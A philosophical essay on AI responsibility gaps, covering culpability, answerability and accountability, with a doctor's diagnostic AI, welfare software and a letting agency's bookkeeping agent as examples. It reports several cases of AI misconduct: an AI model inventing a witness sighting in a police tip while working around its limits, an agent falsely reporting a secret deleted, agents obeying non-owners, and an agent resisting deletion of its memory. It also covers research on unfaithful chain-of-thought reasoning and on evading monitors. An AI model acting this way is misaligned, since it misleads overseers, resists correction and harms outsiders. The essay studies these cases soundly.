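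Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who uses a deep-learning system for diagnosis. The system was trained on well-established cases and classifies a new patient as having a disease. When the patient asks why, the doctor cannot give the reasoning behind the result, because neither she nor, to a large extent, the system's designers can see how it tells a positive case from a negative one.

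Doctors relied on treatments they could not fully explain long before AI. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they could justify this because they knew that it worked. A doctor who knows how often the system is right about patients like this one can justify relying on it in the same way. But she still cannot say what in this patient's scan mattered, and the patient may need to know that to judge whether the system has made a mistake. The gap is therefore real but narrower than the example first suggests, though it is much wider if the hospital tells its doctors nothing about error rates.

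Secrecy can leave the doctor in the same position even when the system's makers understand it fully. Firms hide how their products work to thwart industrial spies and to keep customers dependent on their support. One way to tell this old cause from the new one is to ask whether the doctor could explain the diagnosis if the firm published everything it knew. If she could, the cause is trade secrecy, which the hospital can deal with in the contract, and if not, the cause is how the system learned.

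A moral accountability gap can also open among engineers and their colleagues when they have no regular occasion to discuss what the technology they make is for. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that exchanging reasons builds trust and helps people find out why things went wrong. It also makes them more careful, since a person who expects to explain a decision is more likely to think about its effects beforehand.

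Nyholm and Lang propose that the people involved in opaque medical AI should voluntarily take some responsibility for results that are not strictly their fault. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis would then have someone to turn to. But taking responsibility for a diagnosis doesn't make a doctor better able to explain it, so the proposal helps more with the culpability gap than with this one.

### A benefit decision with rules from a contractor

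Bovens defines public accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a government official, and a forum, such as a parliament or a court. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In Bovens's view, this keeps officials under democratic control, limits corruption, and makes institutions more effective by requiring them to examine their own failures.

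Software has changed who makes many official decisions. Caseworkers used to have a good deal of discretion over benefit claims. Digital systems moved much of that discretion to the IT specialists who turn legislation into software and the analysts who supply the data. Suppose a law withdraws a benefit from anyone who "fails to cooperate". A programmer has to decide whether a missing signature counts, and that decision applies to every claimant in the state. The caseworker who sends out the refusal may not know that anyone made this decision.

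The programmer often works for a private company, which voters cannot remove and which may not want to disclose how its system works. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors that could not or would not explain failures in systems that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits. Agencies also exchange far more data than they once did, so a wrong entry in one office can stop a payment in another, and the claimant may not know where to complain. This is the problem of many hands again, but here the claimant wants someone to explain or correct the decision and may not care who is to blame.

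All of this could happen with a system that doesn't learn. The rule about signatures could be one line of ordinary code, and a confidentiality clause would hide it just as well. If the system does learn, even a contractor who handed over everything might be unable to explain why it had flagged one claimant and not her neighbour.

### An engineer who does not see a duty

Blame and explanation usually concern something that has already happened. Active responsibility concerns the goals people should promote and the harms they should prevent beforehand.

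Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager at an IT company who believes that her products benefit the public by making life more comfortable. She also believes, because of her education or the business culture she grew up in, that it is not her job to limit what they do to people's privacy, well-being or political freedom. An engineer who looks only at a product's technical benefits is in the same position. Other people know their duty and still fail to meet it. Soldiers with a new AI weapon may know that they must obey international law but break it because they were poorly trained or could not resist pressure from their superiors.

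Much of the cause is older than AI. Udo Pesch, a philosopher of technology whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on, observes that engineers have no settled idea of their social role. They may see themselves as scientists, technicians or business people, and so aim at truth, innovation or market share. Because they work in a network of companies and universities, they can easily assume that preventing harm is somebody else's duty. Learning systems add unfamiliar duties, such as anticipating how a model will behave in situations its developer did not choose.

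This gap matters because no other mechanism takes effect this early. The state cannot check every professional decision, and courts generally cannot act until someone can prove harm.

### Fatalism, deflationism and solutionism

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make three criticisms of earlier answers to the problem. One is that Matthias and Sparrow fall into "fatalism", the belief that the responsibility gap is new and intractable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that bureaucracies had culpability gaps long before machine learning, and that better design can reduce the gaps that AI creates.

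"Deflationism" is the belief that the gap is neither new nor a problem. The chief example is Simpson and Müller's comparison with bridges and their tolerance levels. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they object that nobody yet knows how to set a tolerance level for AI, so the comparison assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Designers may not be able to tell whether a system distributes its errors fairly. If a software firm has never checked whether its agent misdirects refunds more often for tenants with foreign names, it cannot claim to have met a standard that forbids this.

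They also object to letting experts decide what is safe enough. Courts that judge medical negligence used to rely exclusively on professional opinion, but have been moving away from it because it can be biased, be too conservative, or reflect the profession's interests. This criticism is partly unfair to Simpson and Müller, who want public authorities to set the standard. But they also want the failure rate to be as low as the technology allows, and the authorities will mostly have to ask engineers how low that is. Engineers who only have to match what is already feasible also have little reason to look for something better.

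"Solutionism" is the belief that a new technical or legal tool can solve the whole problem. The technical version relies on explainable AI, meaning systems whose workings a user can study and understand. But if a few specialists can explain a crash months later, that does not show that anyone could have predicted it. Blame also does not always require explainability. A commander can be to blame for civilian deaths because she sent a weapon on a mission knowing that she could not predict what it would do.

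Legal responsibility relies on making someone pay. Changing liability rules may compensate victims, but a rich company can treat damages as a cost of doing business, and a risky practice that has not yet hurt anyone incurs no damages. Liability also works badly for harms that come from many small faults. It would be odd to sue one motorist for her share of a city's pollution, though her friends may reasonably criticise her for driving everywhere.

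Santoni de Sio and Mecacci concede that many writers know they are dealing with only one part of the problem, so solutionism is more a temptation than a position anyone defends. "Deflationism" also covers two views that *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* separates. Some people doubt that the gaps exist, while others accept that they do but are not very concerned. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are in the first group, and Simpson and Müller are in the second. Among those who are concerned, the same chapter distinguishes optimists, who think people can fill the gaps, from pessimists. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are optimists, and their remedy is meaningful human control. This requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its acts be traceable to someone who understands both the system and their own role.

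### Are the four gaps one kind of thing?

Only the culpability gap clearly fits the usual idea of a responsibility gap, which requires a harm and no one to hold responsible for it. The doctor's case need not involve harm, because the diagnosis may be correct. There is also an obvious person to hold responsible, the doctor, who owes the patient reasons and can't give them. The welfare agency likewise owes the claimant an explanation, whether or not the refusal was right.

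The active responsibility gap fits worst. If the IT manager should have seen that her product would expose people's private messages and didn't, she has failed in a duty and is to blame for what follows. An active responsibility gap will therefore often rule out a culpability gap for the same harm.

The exception is a person who could not reasonably have been expected to see the duty. The manager in Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example fails to see hers because of her upbringing and surroundings. Her case is a very mild version of that of JoJo, the dictator's son who never learned that torture was wrong. If her background excuses her, the active gap has produced a culpability gap, since the one person who could have prevented the harm is not to blame for it. But this excuse does not usually apply in companies, because an adult who works with software has many chances to learn that it can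 hurt people, and her employer has a duty to make sure she does.

The four gaps are thus connected more by their causes and effects than by a shared definition. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci could fairly reply that "responsibility" has several senses, and that each gap is a failure of responsibility in one of those senses. Separating the gaps is also useful in practice, because a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis needs a different remedy from a manager who ignores a risk. But a hospital or ministry learns very little from "there is a responsibility gap" unless it also knows which kind. Veluwenkamp has a similar complaint about the concept and would replace it with two others: difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and badly distributed control. Neither covers a patient who doesn't want to blame anyone and only wants an explanation.

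### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages for its developer, Anthropic. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude falsely claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

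ABC News also reports that Claude's instructions banned opening or logging in to accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but did not ban sending forms in general. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, more than ten weeks later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several kinds of unintended behaviour and calls their real-world impact minimal.

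The tip probably did not open a culpability gap. Anyone who lets a model make up its own tasks on live websites can predict that it will fill in forms, and that some forms go to people who act on them, even though nobody at Anthropic could have predicted that Claude would pose as a witness in this case. Banning form submissions or giving Claude copied pages to practise on would have been an easy precaution. Anthropic was also the developer, operator and user, so no other company shared the blame. Outsiders lack the evidence to tell whether one employee was careless or several made small slips, but that doesn't show that nobody was to blame. The harm was slight only because the tip went to spam, not because of anything Anthropic did.

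Anthropic could also explain much of what happened, because it had transcripts of what Claude did and could say what task and instructions had led to the tip. It is harder to explain why Claude invented a sighting instead of choosing a harmless task, such as finding a date on the page. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. That explanation fits a model that gets round a fee to reach some data better than one that fills in a form nobody had told it to leave alone. So a narrow moral accountability gap remains around the choice of task. The gap was much wider for ten weeks, because apparently nobody at the company knew there was anything to explain.

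The public accountability gap nearly opened. Anthropic did not exercise public power by sending a tip, but police exercise it when they follow one up. If detectives had questioned somebody because of Claude's message, they would have owed that person an explanation, and they could not have given a true one until October.

Afterwards the police acted rather like one of Bovens's forums. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that officials met Anthropic's representatives, and the department publicly passed judgement on the delay. The wider public has had to rely mostly on what Anthropic chose to disclose. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company's report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed and the share of runs in which the behaviour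 appeared.

The active responsibility gap is the clearest one in this case. Whoever wrote the list of forbidden actions evidently saw a duty to protect outsiders, but did not notice that an ordinary form could mislead a murder investigation, and left Claude to judge what counted as destructive. Checks also came late. Rijo reports that Anthropic began reviewing transcripts in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests, and only later searched other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company was more like the badly trained soldiers than the manager who sees no duty at all.

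Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring works, and it is changing Claude's training. According to a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR (2026), the company thinks clearer limits on targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures, but that it cannot rely on clear instructions alone because vague tasks come up every day in ordinary use. Someone at Anthropic had the duty to take such precautions before July, which is a reason to blame the company.

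### Matching the gaps to answerability and accountability

The names of the four gaps are easy to confuse with the faces of responsibility that Watson and Shoemaker distinguished. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "moral accountability" to mean a duty to explain, so a gap in it is a failure of answerability. Their term "culpability" is closest to what Watson calls accountability. In the table, both terms apply to the people involved, not to the AI system.

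| Gap | Answerability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Can be intact, if people can say what they did and why | Nobody is a fitting target of blame, though someone may still owe redress |
| Moral accountability | Fails, because people owe reasons that they cannot give | Can be intact |
| Public accountability | Fails, because citizens cannot get the reasons that officials owe them | Weaker in practice, because a forum cannot judge what nobody explains to it |
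| Active responsibility | Can be intact | Usually intact, because a person who neglects a duty can deserve blame |

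## Can an AI system be answerable without being accountable?

Suppose the letting agency's bookkeeping agent pays a deposit into a fraudster's account, and the clerk asks it why. The agent explains that an email changed the tenant's account number, which is what a human colleague might have written. If giving this explanation makes the agent answerable, the next question is whether it is also to blame.

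Today's AI agents are probably less answerable than they sound. They can give reasons and sometimes act on new ones, but their explanations of why they acted are unreliable. Their acts are their own only in a weak sense, and they are not appropriate targets of blame, though people could arrange for one to pay damages. Philosophers dispute all of these claims, and some of the disagreement depends on experimental results.

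### Whose act is it?

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) gives the least demanding account of artificial agency. It defines an agent as something that responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether something counts as an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which of its features an observer considers. An agent that checks its inbox every half hour starts work by itself from the clerk's point of view, but not from that of an engineer who can see the timer.

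On this account, an agent is good if all its actions respect a threshold and evil if any action violates it. The agent needs no free will or mental states, and it need not be responsible for anything. Floridi and Sanders can therefore call a program a source of evil without deciding whether anyone may blame it. The rule is severe. If the threshold were no misdirected payments, the bookkeeping agent would be evil after its first mistake, and so would most human clerks. The account also sets a low bar for agency. Matthias's elevators would count as agents, though few people would say that an elevator that parks badly is acting on its own aims.

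In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) requires a little more of an intentional agent, which must have something like beliefs and goals and act on the goals in light of the beliefs. If people can explain a thing's behaviour only by treating it as such an agent, List thinks they have a provisional reason to accept that it is one. Economists treat firms this way. A language-model agent seems to qualify too, because it would be hard to explain why it opened the tenant's file without mentioning the refund it was trying to make.

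But the refund was the clerk's goal. A better candidate for an aim of the agent's own is the character that training gives a model, meaning its settled tendencies across many tasks. But an observer still has to separate those tendencies from the effects of whatever surrounds the model. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, memory files and their own virtual computers, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. One agent, Quinn, ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. When a researcher asked about the prison sentence of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, Quinn had already listed the main facts in its reasoning when the service broke off with an "unknown error". Shapira and colleagues attribute the interruption to the company that provides the model, though a user might have thought Quinn was being evasive.

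Some tendencies can also depend on a single instruction. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and traces this behavior to a line in the model's instructions to be "direct, honest, and bold". If one line determines whether a model helps with a cover-up, the help is weak evidence about the model's character, although many people also behave worse when their boss asks them to be bold.

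Some philosophers would say that stability is beside the point, because an act can be an agent's own only if something matters to the agent. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes this argument:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to its actions can be morally responsible.
2. Commitment requires mental states that mean something to the agent itself, and the ability to take an action as one's own.
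3. An agent with these has the kind of free will that responsibility needs.
4. Language models have neither.
5. So language models are not morally responsible for anything.

Keshet's example for the second step is a thermometer that shows 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard can be mistaken, because the thought means something to her. Keshet considers language models to be like the thermometer. At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and a procedure selects one. The same question can therefore get different answers, but Keshet argues that this variation is not a choice, because randomness doesn't make anyone the author of the result.

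Keshet's point about randomness is right but proves little, because engineers can switch the randomness off without making the model more or less responsible. The fourth step needs more support than Keshet gives it. Keshet allows that meaning may have a physical basis in people, so describing a machine's mechanism cannot by itself rule meaning out. Keshet also argues that a model trained on text connects words only to other words. This applies less well to an agent that can send a payment and see the bank return it. Keshet describes training as imitating human text, without any sampling, but developers now also use reinforcement learning, which involves sampling.

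None of this shows that anything matters to a language model. If attributability requires caring, nobody knows how to check whether a model meets that requirement. If it requires only that an act come from the system's own stable tendencies, rather than from a filter or a stranger's instructions, then some but not all acts of current agents are attributable to them.

### Do models give their real reasons?

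*Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a forum post, points out that until recently anything able to give reasons for its actions could also be held to account for them. Nobody had reason to ask whether the two could occur separately. Language models can produce a justification for almost anything, including opposite conclusions, but the clerk wants to know whether the email was actually why the agent paid the wrong account.

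A reasoning model may not tell her, even though it writes out its working, or "chain of thought", before it answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether this working reveals what influenced the answer. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its working mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working did so in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

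Those models are now old, but later work has mostly added complications. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%, a pattern similar to blaming others for wrong answers and taking credit for right ones.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the clerk might reread a file because a colleague raised an eyebrow, and then find a wrong date. If she cites the date without mentioning the eyebrow, she has still given her real reason. The objection is good, but the experiments behind it used small models (three to eight billion parameters), so the results may not apply to larger ones.

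The difficulty of the task also matters. According to work reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, much as a person needs paper for long division. In easier cases it can be "performative", and the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic researchers traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found it inventing plausible steps towards an answer the user had supplied. Copying an account number takes hardly any reasoning, so the clerk may have asked about the kind of task where the model's reply is least reliable.

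Karvonen and colleagues used no planted hints. They ran several models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collected 30 responses to each. Another AI model picked out unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find what caused it, usually in 5 to 15 experiments per case. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses when two of the code's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the inputs were named "a" and "b" instead, it misdescribed the code in 1 of 30.

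The researchers then tested whether an AI model could predict which edits would change another model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of three tools for reading the other model's internal activity than with the transcript alone. Outsiders therefore cannot yet use such tools to confirm the reason an agent gave for its behaviour.

Training may help, since models that practised predicting how edits would change their own behaviour improved substantially, even on types of case not in their training. But training them to explain their behaviour in their own words, which is closer to what the clerk wants, gave mixed results. Success on hint tests is also a poor predictor of success elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that raised scores by 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on ordinary test questions.

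*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied a related problem, in which models depart from a source document they are supposed to follow. In 65.1% of its reasoning traces on the relevant documents, Claude argued that the source was misinformation before departing from it. When GPT-4o departed from the source, it most often didn't mention doing so in its reasoning. The paper treats Claude's pattern as more dangerous for monitoring, because the reasoning looks responsible and the monitor may not know the original instruction. For answerability, Claude's pattern seems better, since a reader can at least find the reason and dispute it.

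People are unreliable about their reasons too. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right and said they chose it for its quality. Nobody concluded from this that shoppers are not answerable, so answerability cannot require perfect self-knowledge. But an agent that leaves out the real reason more often than it includes it gives an unreliable account of its own conduct.

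### Do they change course for a better reason?

Explaining a past action can commit the speaker to acting a certain way in future. If a manager says he skipped a check because he was in a hurry, he has more or less conceded that he should check when he isn't, and his colleagues can hold him to it. Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that ordinary speech is full of such commitments, each owed to a particular person. If a chatbot tells a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at eight, but that is the showtime in Hong Kong, somebody owes the user an apology. If the chatbot then promises to be more careful, the user seems entitled to hold it to that promise.

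Many writers treat the chatbot as a proxy through which its owner makes the commitment. Löhr thinks this view fails to make sense of the conversation, and concludes that either chatbots do not really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility. The proxy view works well enough for a promise to refund money, which the owner can keep, but less well for a promise to be more careful, because the chatbot itself would have to take more care.

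*Agents of Chaos* shows how such commitments can fail. Shapira and colleagues deliberately put the agents under pressure and did not try to measure how often things go wrong, so their cases show what can happen rather than what usually does. One agent, Ash, announced more than a dozen times that it was "done responding" and then replied to the next person who wrote. In another case, a researcher who was not Ash's owner asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone, although the email was still in the mailbox.

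Other cases look more like answerability. A researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Mira complied and Doug refused. When the agents later posted summaries of their day, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was using friendly conversation as cover to probe their systems. Mira replied that it had missed the pattern and would stop complying with such requests. Nobody had told the agents to discuss it. Mira's original reasoning was visible, Doug gave a better reason, and Mira adopted a new policy, roughly as one would hope a junior colleague would.

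But agents also change course for bad reasons. Ash had published a document that named six researchers without their consent. When one of them complained, Ash apologised and offered to remove his name. The researcher rejected this and every later offer as inadequate. Over about the next hour, Ash deleted researchers' names from its memory files, showed him what it had removed, and agreed to leave the server, though it refused to delete its whole memory. When Ash's owner then told it that the server belonged to Ash, it immediately agreed to stay. The complaint was justified at the start, but after that Ash seems to have responded mainly to the researcher's persistence.

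Moral reasons should also carry the same weight however someone words a request. An agent called Jarvis refused to give a stranger a Social Security number contained in an email. When the stranger asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it, including the number. The owner's interest in privacy was the same both times. In a 2025 study that Keshet cites, Cheung, Maier and Lieder found a similar weakness in language models' moral advice. They gave models and people dilemmas worded in two ways, so that "yes" to one version meant "no" to the other. Unlike the people, most of the models tended to answer "no" to both versions, so their advice changed with the wording. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

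Whether something responds to reasons depends largely on how its behaviour would change if the reasons were different, and researchers can test this. On the evidence so far, agents respond to some moral reasons in some settings, so Keshet's likely objection that they respond only to statistical patterns seems too strong. Their responsiveness also distinguishes them from Shoemaker's psychopath, who could see nothing in favour of leaving his neighbour alone. Jarvis could evidently take privacy into account when the request mentioned the number, but not when the number was buried in an email.

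### What would blame or punishment need?

A perfectly answerable agent might still be the wrong sort of thing to blame. According to a comment on the forum post about AI reasoning, a language model cannot make amends or suffer penalties, nobody can compel it to do anything or rely on its testimony, and it does not persist as one coherent thing. A company is a useful comparison, since people do hold companies accountable.

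| What blame or sanction may need | A company | An AI agent today |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to suffer | None of its own, though its members have it | Unknown |
| Lasting identity | Legal registration and continuous records | Files and weights that others can copy, edit or delete |
| Assets | Its own money and property | Whatever its owner lets it use |
| Power to make amends | Can apologise, pay and change its rules | Can apologise, but pays with other people's property |

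Unlike Sparrow, List doesn't require that punishment make its target suffer, a requirement that would rule out companies as well as machines. On List's account, an agent fit to be held responsible must meet versions of the knowledge and control conditions, and must also be able to make moral judgements about its choices and act on them. Companies can meet these conditions because they have ethics committees and compliance departments. Critics can challenge a company with moral reasons and expect a reply, which makes it what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls "conversable". List sees no barrier in principle to an AI system meeting the same conditions, though none did in 2021. On this view, regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if the system or its legal representatives are fit to be held responsible, perhaps with assets or insurance behind them.

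In *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, Da Silva (2022) replies that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically hard and there are other ways to check a system's quality. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that companies and AI agents differ too much to serve as models for each other. List acknowledges that people make up a company but only build and run an AI system. A company may therefore be able to reason morally only because its members can. List answers that it only matters whether the company can reason morally, not how.

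This answer is more convincing about reasoning than about sanctions. A fine works on a company because shareholders dislike losing money and managers dislike explaining the loss to them. A fine on an AI agent with a bank balance would not work this way, because there is no one inside the agent who would mind losing the money.

It is also unclear what a punishment would apply to. Four of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on the same model and differed mainly in their files and history. A researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner, opened a new private channel, and got Ash to delete the files that held its memory and character. If Ash had done something terrible the day before, little of the agent that did it would have remained to punish. Ash also offered to make amends by leaving, but because it owned nothing, the loss would have fallen on its owner and the other people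 who relied on it.

Ash could apologise for a wrong, but its conduct showed no settled sense of whom it answered to. Another researcher, also not its owner, got it to hand over a list of 124 emails by claiming the matter was urgent. Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents do not reliably behave as if accountable to their owners, and tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or forcefully. Even if an agent did behave as if accountable, that would not make it a fitting target of blame, since a well-trained dog can behave that way too.

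Retraining a model differs from a sanction such as a fine. A fine gives a company a reason to behave better and leaves it to decide how, whereas retraining adjusts a model's weights until the behaviour stops, whether or not the model has grasped any reason. Retraining therefore belongs with the curing and training that Strawson associated with agents who are exempt from blame. It can also affect agents that did nothing wrong, since a single model may run thousands of them, and retraining it because one stole a deposit changes all the rest.

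Shutdown looks more like a punishment because it takes something away, but the agent loses something only if it has a stake in carrying on. Ash refused to delete its whole memory, saying it would "cease existing as a coherent agent". That is weak evidence of a stake, since language models learn from a great deal of writing by people who want to stay alive. Shutting down an agent with no such stake is like disposing of equipment. If the agent does have a stake, Sparrow's dilemma returns, and people would have to ask whether they could treat it as equipment at all.

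*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community can separate, so that an AI could be open to sanctions without having a vote and without anyone settling whether it is conscious. The model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship even though nobody thinks the ship is guilty. The owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, but officials can seize the ship in the harbour and sell it to pay a claim. The paper's example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then does harm, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

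This is a sensible way to pay victims and stop a dangerous program, but it is less clear that it makes the agent accountable in the way a person is. Arresting a ship usually puts pressure on an owner, who may come to court to defend it. If an agent has no owner, nobody would come, and the court would collect money without calling anyone to account.

### What the "answerable only" verdict assumes

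Calling a system answerable but not accountable means siding with Shoemaker against Smith, who thinks an agent cannot be one without the other. List's conditions lead to a conclusion similar to Smith's. Under them, an agent that can judge its choices morally, and has enough knowledge and control, is fit to be held responsible whether or not it can suffer. "Answerable only" would then describe, at most, an agent that can discuss its choices but lacks the knowledge or control to make them well.

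The verdict also assumes that an agent can answer for an act without caring about it. If Keshet is right that an answer requires someone to vouch for it, the agent is neither answerable nor accountable, and the paragraph on the clerk's screen is only text that may help her find the fault.

Even without that objection, the agents now in use are not good enough for the label. How much better they would have to be depends on what is at stake. To trace one misdirected deposit, the clerk could manage with a record of the emails the agent had read, which may be more reliable than the agent's own explanation. If the agent had turned down a tenant's application, its reasons would matter more, because the tenant might want to dispute them.

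Finally, the verdict rests on the assumption that blame is appropriate only if an agent deserves it. Pragmatists would ask only whether sanctioning the agent is useful. Suppose the bookkeeping agent owned £50,000, given to it by the software firm, and a court could order the agent to repay tenants. It would then be appropriate to demand redress from the agent, so the agent would be accountable in that one respect. The tenant would get her deposit back, but she would have no more reason to resent the agent than before.

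## If an AI is only answerable, who is accountable for the harm?

Today's AI agents own nothing, so a tenant whose deposit has gone to a fraudster can seek repayment only from the people who built, deployed or used the agent. These people mostly do stay accountable. Many writers think this is because the machine cannot be, but that reason is incomplete, since a harm can also leave everybody blameless. What people owe the tenant depends on how they are connected to her loss. They can have a duty to explain, apologise or repay even when they are not at fault and so cannot be blamed.

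### A dilemma for the gap

Two claims that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks make about agency together create a dilemma for anyone who believes in responsibility gaps. If a machine is a minimal agent, with goals but no grasp of moral reasons, it is exempt from blame as a small child is, and no blame was fitting for what it did. If it is a moral agent, it is itself to blame. Neither case leaves blame that is fitting but that no one bears.

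*Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) presents a similar choice. Depending on how one thinks of AI agency, the supposed gap is either the old problem of many hands or the equally old question of whether a group can be responsible as a whole.

The feeling that somebody must be to blame cannot make an organisation or a piece of software a moral agent. The philosopher David Copp considers a case in which every member of an organisation has a good excuse or justification for their part in something terrible. He finds it implausible that nobody is to blame and concludes that the organisation must itself be a moral agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that an organisation might respond only to self-interest, and that no intuition about blame, however strong, could then make it a moral agent. Likewise, even if the tenant is certain that somebody is to blame, this does not give the bookkeeping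 agent the capacity to bear blame.

An agent with partial agency seems to fit neither side of the dilemma. Suppose a fraudster emails the letting agency a new account number for a tenant's refund, and the agent telephones the tenant to confirm it. The fraudster, who has taken over her phone number, answers but gets her previous address wrong. The agent notices and recognises that the real tenant may lose her money, but pays anyway to finish the day's refunds by five. When the clerk later asks why, the agent tells her this. A four-year-old could not have seen the reason for stopping, so the comparison with young children, on which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks rely, no longer fits. The agent has wronged the tenant. But suppose also that the agent is not a fitting target of blame.

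Whether this case escapes the dilemma depends on why the agent is not a fitting target. Perhaps it can weigh the tenant's interests but cannot take up her point of view. Shoemaker would then let people criticise its judgement but not be angry with it, so no fitting anger would lack a target. Or perhaps the agent deserves blame but cannot be punished, like a swindler who dies before his trial. The blame is then its own, and the tenant lacks the chance to see anyone punished. Smith, who thinks that anything answerable is open to moral criticism, would probably prefer the second description.

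Partial agency therefore does not create fitting blame that belongs to nobody. It does mean that an AI can commit a wrong that it could see the reason against but cannot put right, which neither a storm nor a toddler can do. This makes the tenant's search for somebody else more reasonable than Veluwenkamp and Hindriks allow, although she may not find anyone.

### Does accountability stay with people?

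A common argument says that she will. It runs as follows:

1. When a person gives a task to another agent, accountability for the result passes to that agent only if the agent can bear it.
2. An AI that is only answerable cannot bear it.
3. So accountability does not pass to the AI.
4. So it stays with the people who gave the AI its task.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that a public bureaucracy can keep its democratic legitimacy only by attributing all responsibility to moral agents, and that nobody may assume an AI system is one. Humans must therefore be responsible for everything the organisation does, including what it does with AI, outside vendors or consultants. The paper presents this as a restatement of Max Weber's case for bureaucracy, and adds that it remains feasible with AI.

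It also requires that these humans have both something to fear from punishment and discretion over what happens. A person who fears punishment but has no discretion is in what the researcher M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", and absorbs the blame for a system much as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

The argument's last step, that accountability *stays* with people, is flawed because it assumes that they already had it. Like an AI, a river cannot be accountable, but nobody concludes that some person must be accountable for every flood.

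This assumption is often true of duties. If the letting agency's manager asks his four-year-old to watch a pan of hot oil, the duty to watch it remains his, because the child cannot take it on. Likewise, the agency keeps its duty to return deposits to the right people, whatever software it buys. But a person can do everything a duty requires and still fail to prevent the harm. So the argument shows that people keep their duties of care when they delegate to an AI, but not that they deserve blame whenever something goes wrong.

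An organisation also cannot fix this just by naming someone as responsible. *No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on the views of people who work with AI, uses "nominal responsibility" for cases in which someone is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. One AI engineer it quotes found it difficult to "point the finger at someone". A rule that a human must always be accountable is a good reason to give someone real authority beforehand, because without that authority the rule mostly produces scapegoats.

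People therefore owe something for a harm only if they have some connection to it. Four connections are worth testing: they were at fault earlier, they had a role in supervising the AI, they profited from a risk they chose to create, or they contributed to the harm without being at fault.

### Earlier fault

The most familiar connection to a harm is an earlier mistake. In one of Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's examples, the safety officers at a factory neglect crucial precautions and a machine injures a worker. The machine's operators have an excuse, because checking the precautions wasn't their job. The safety officers are to blame, even though they were nowhere near the accident.

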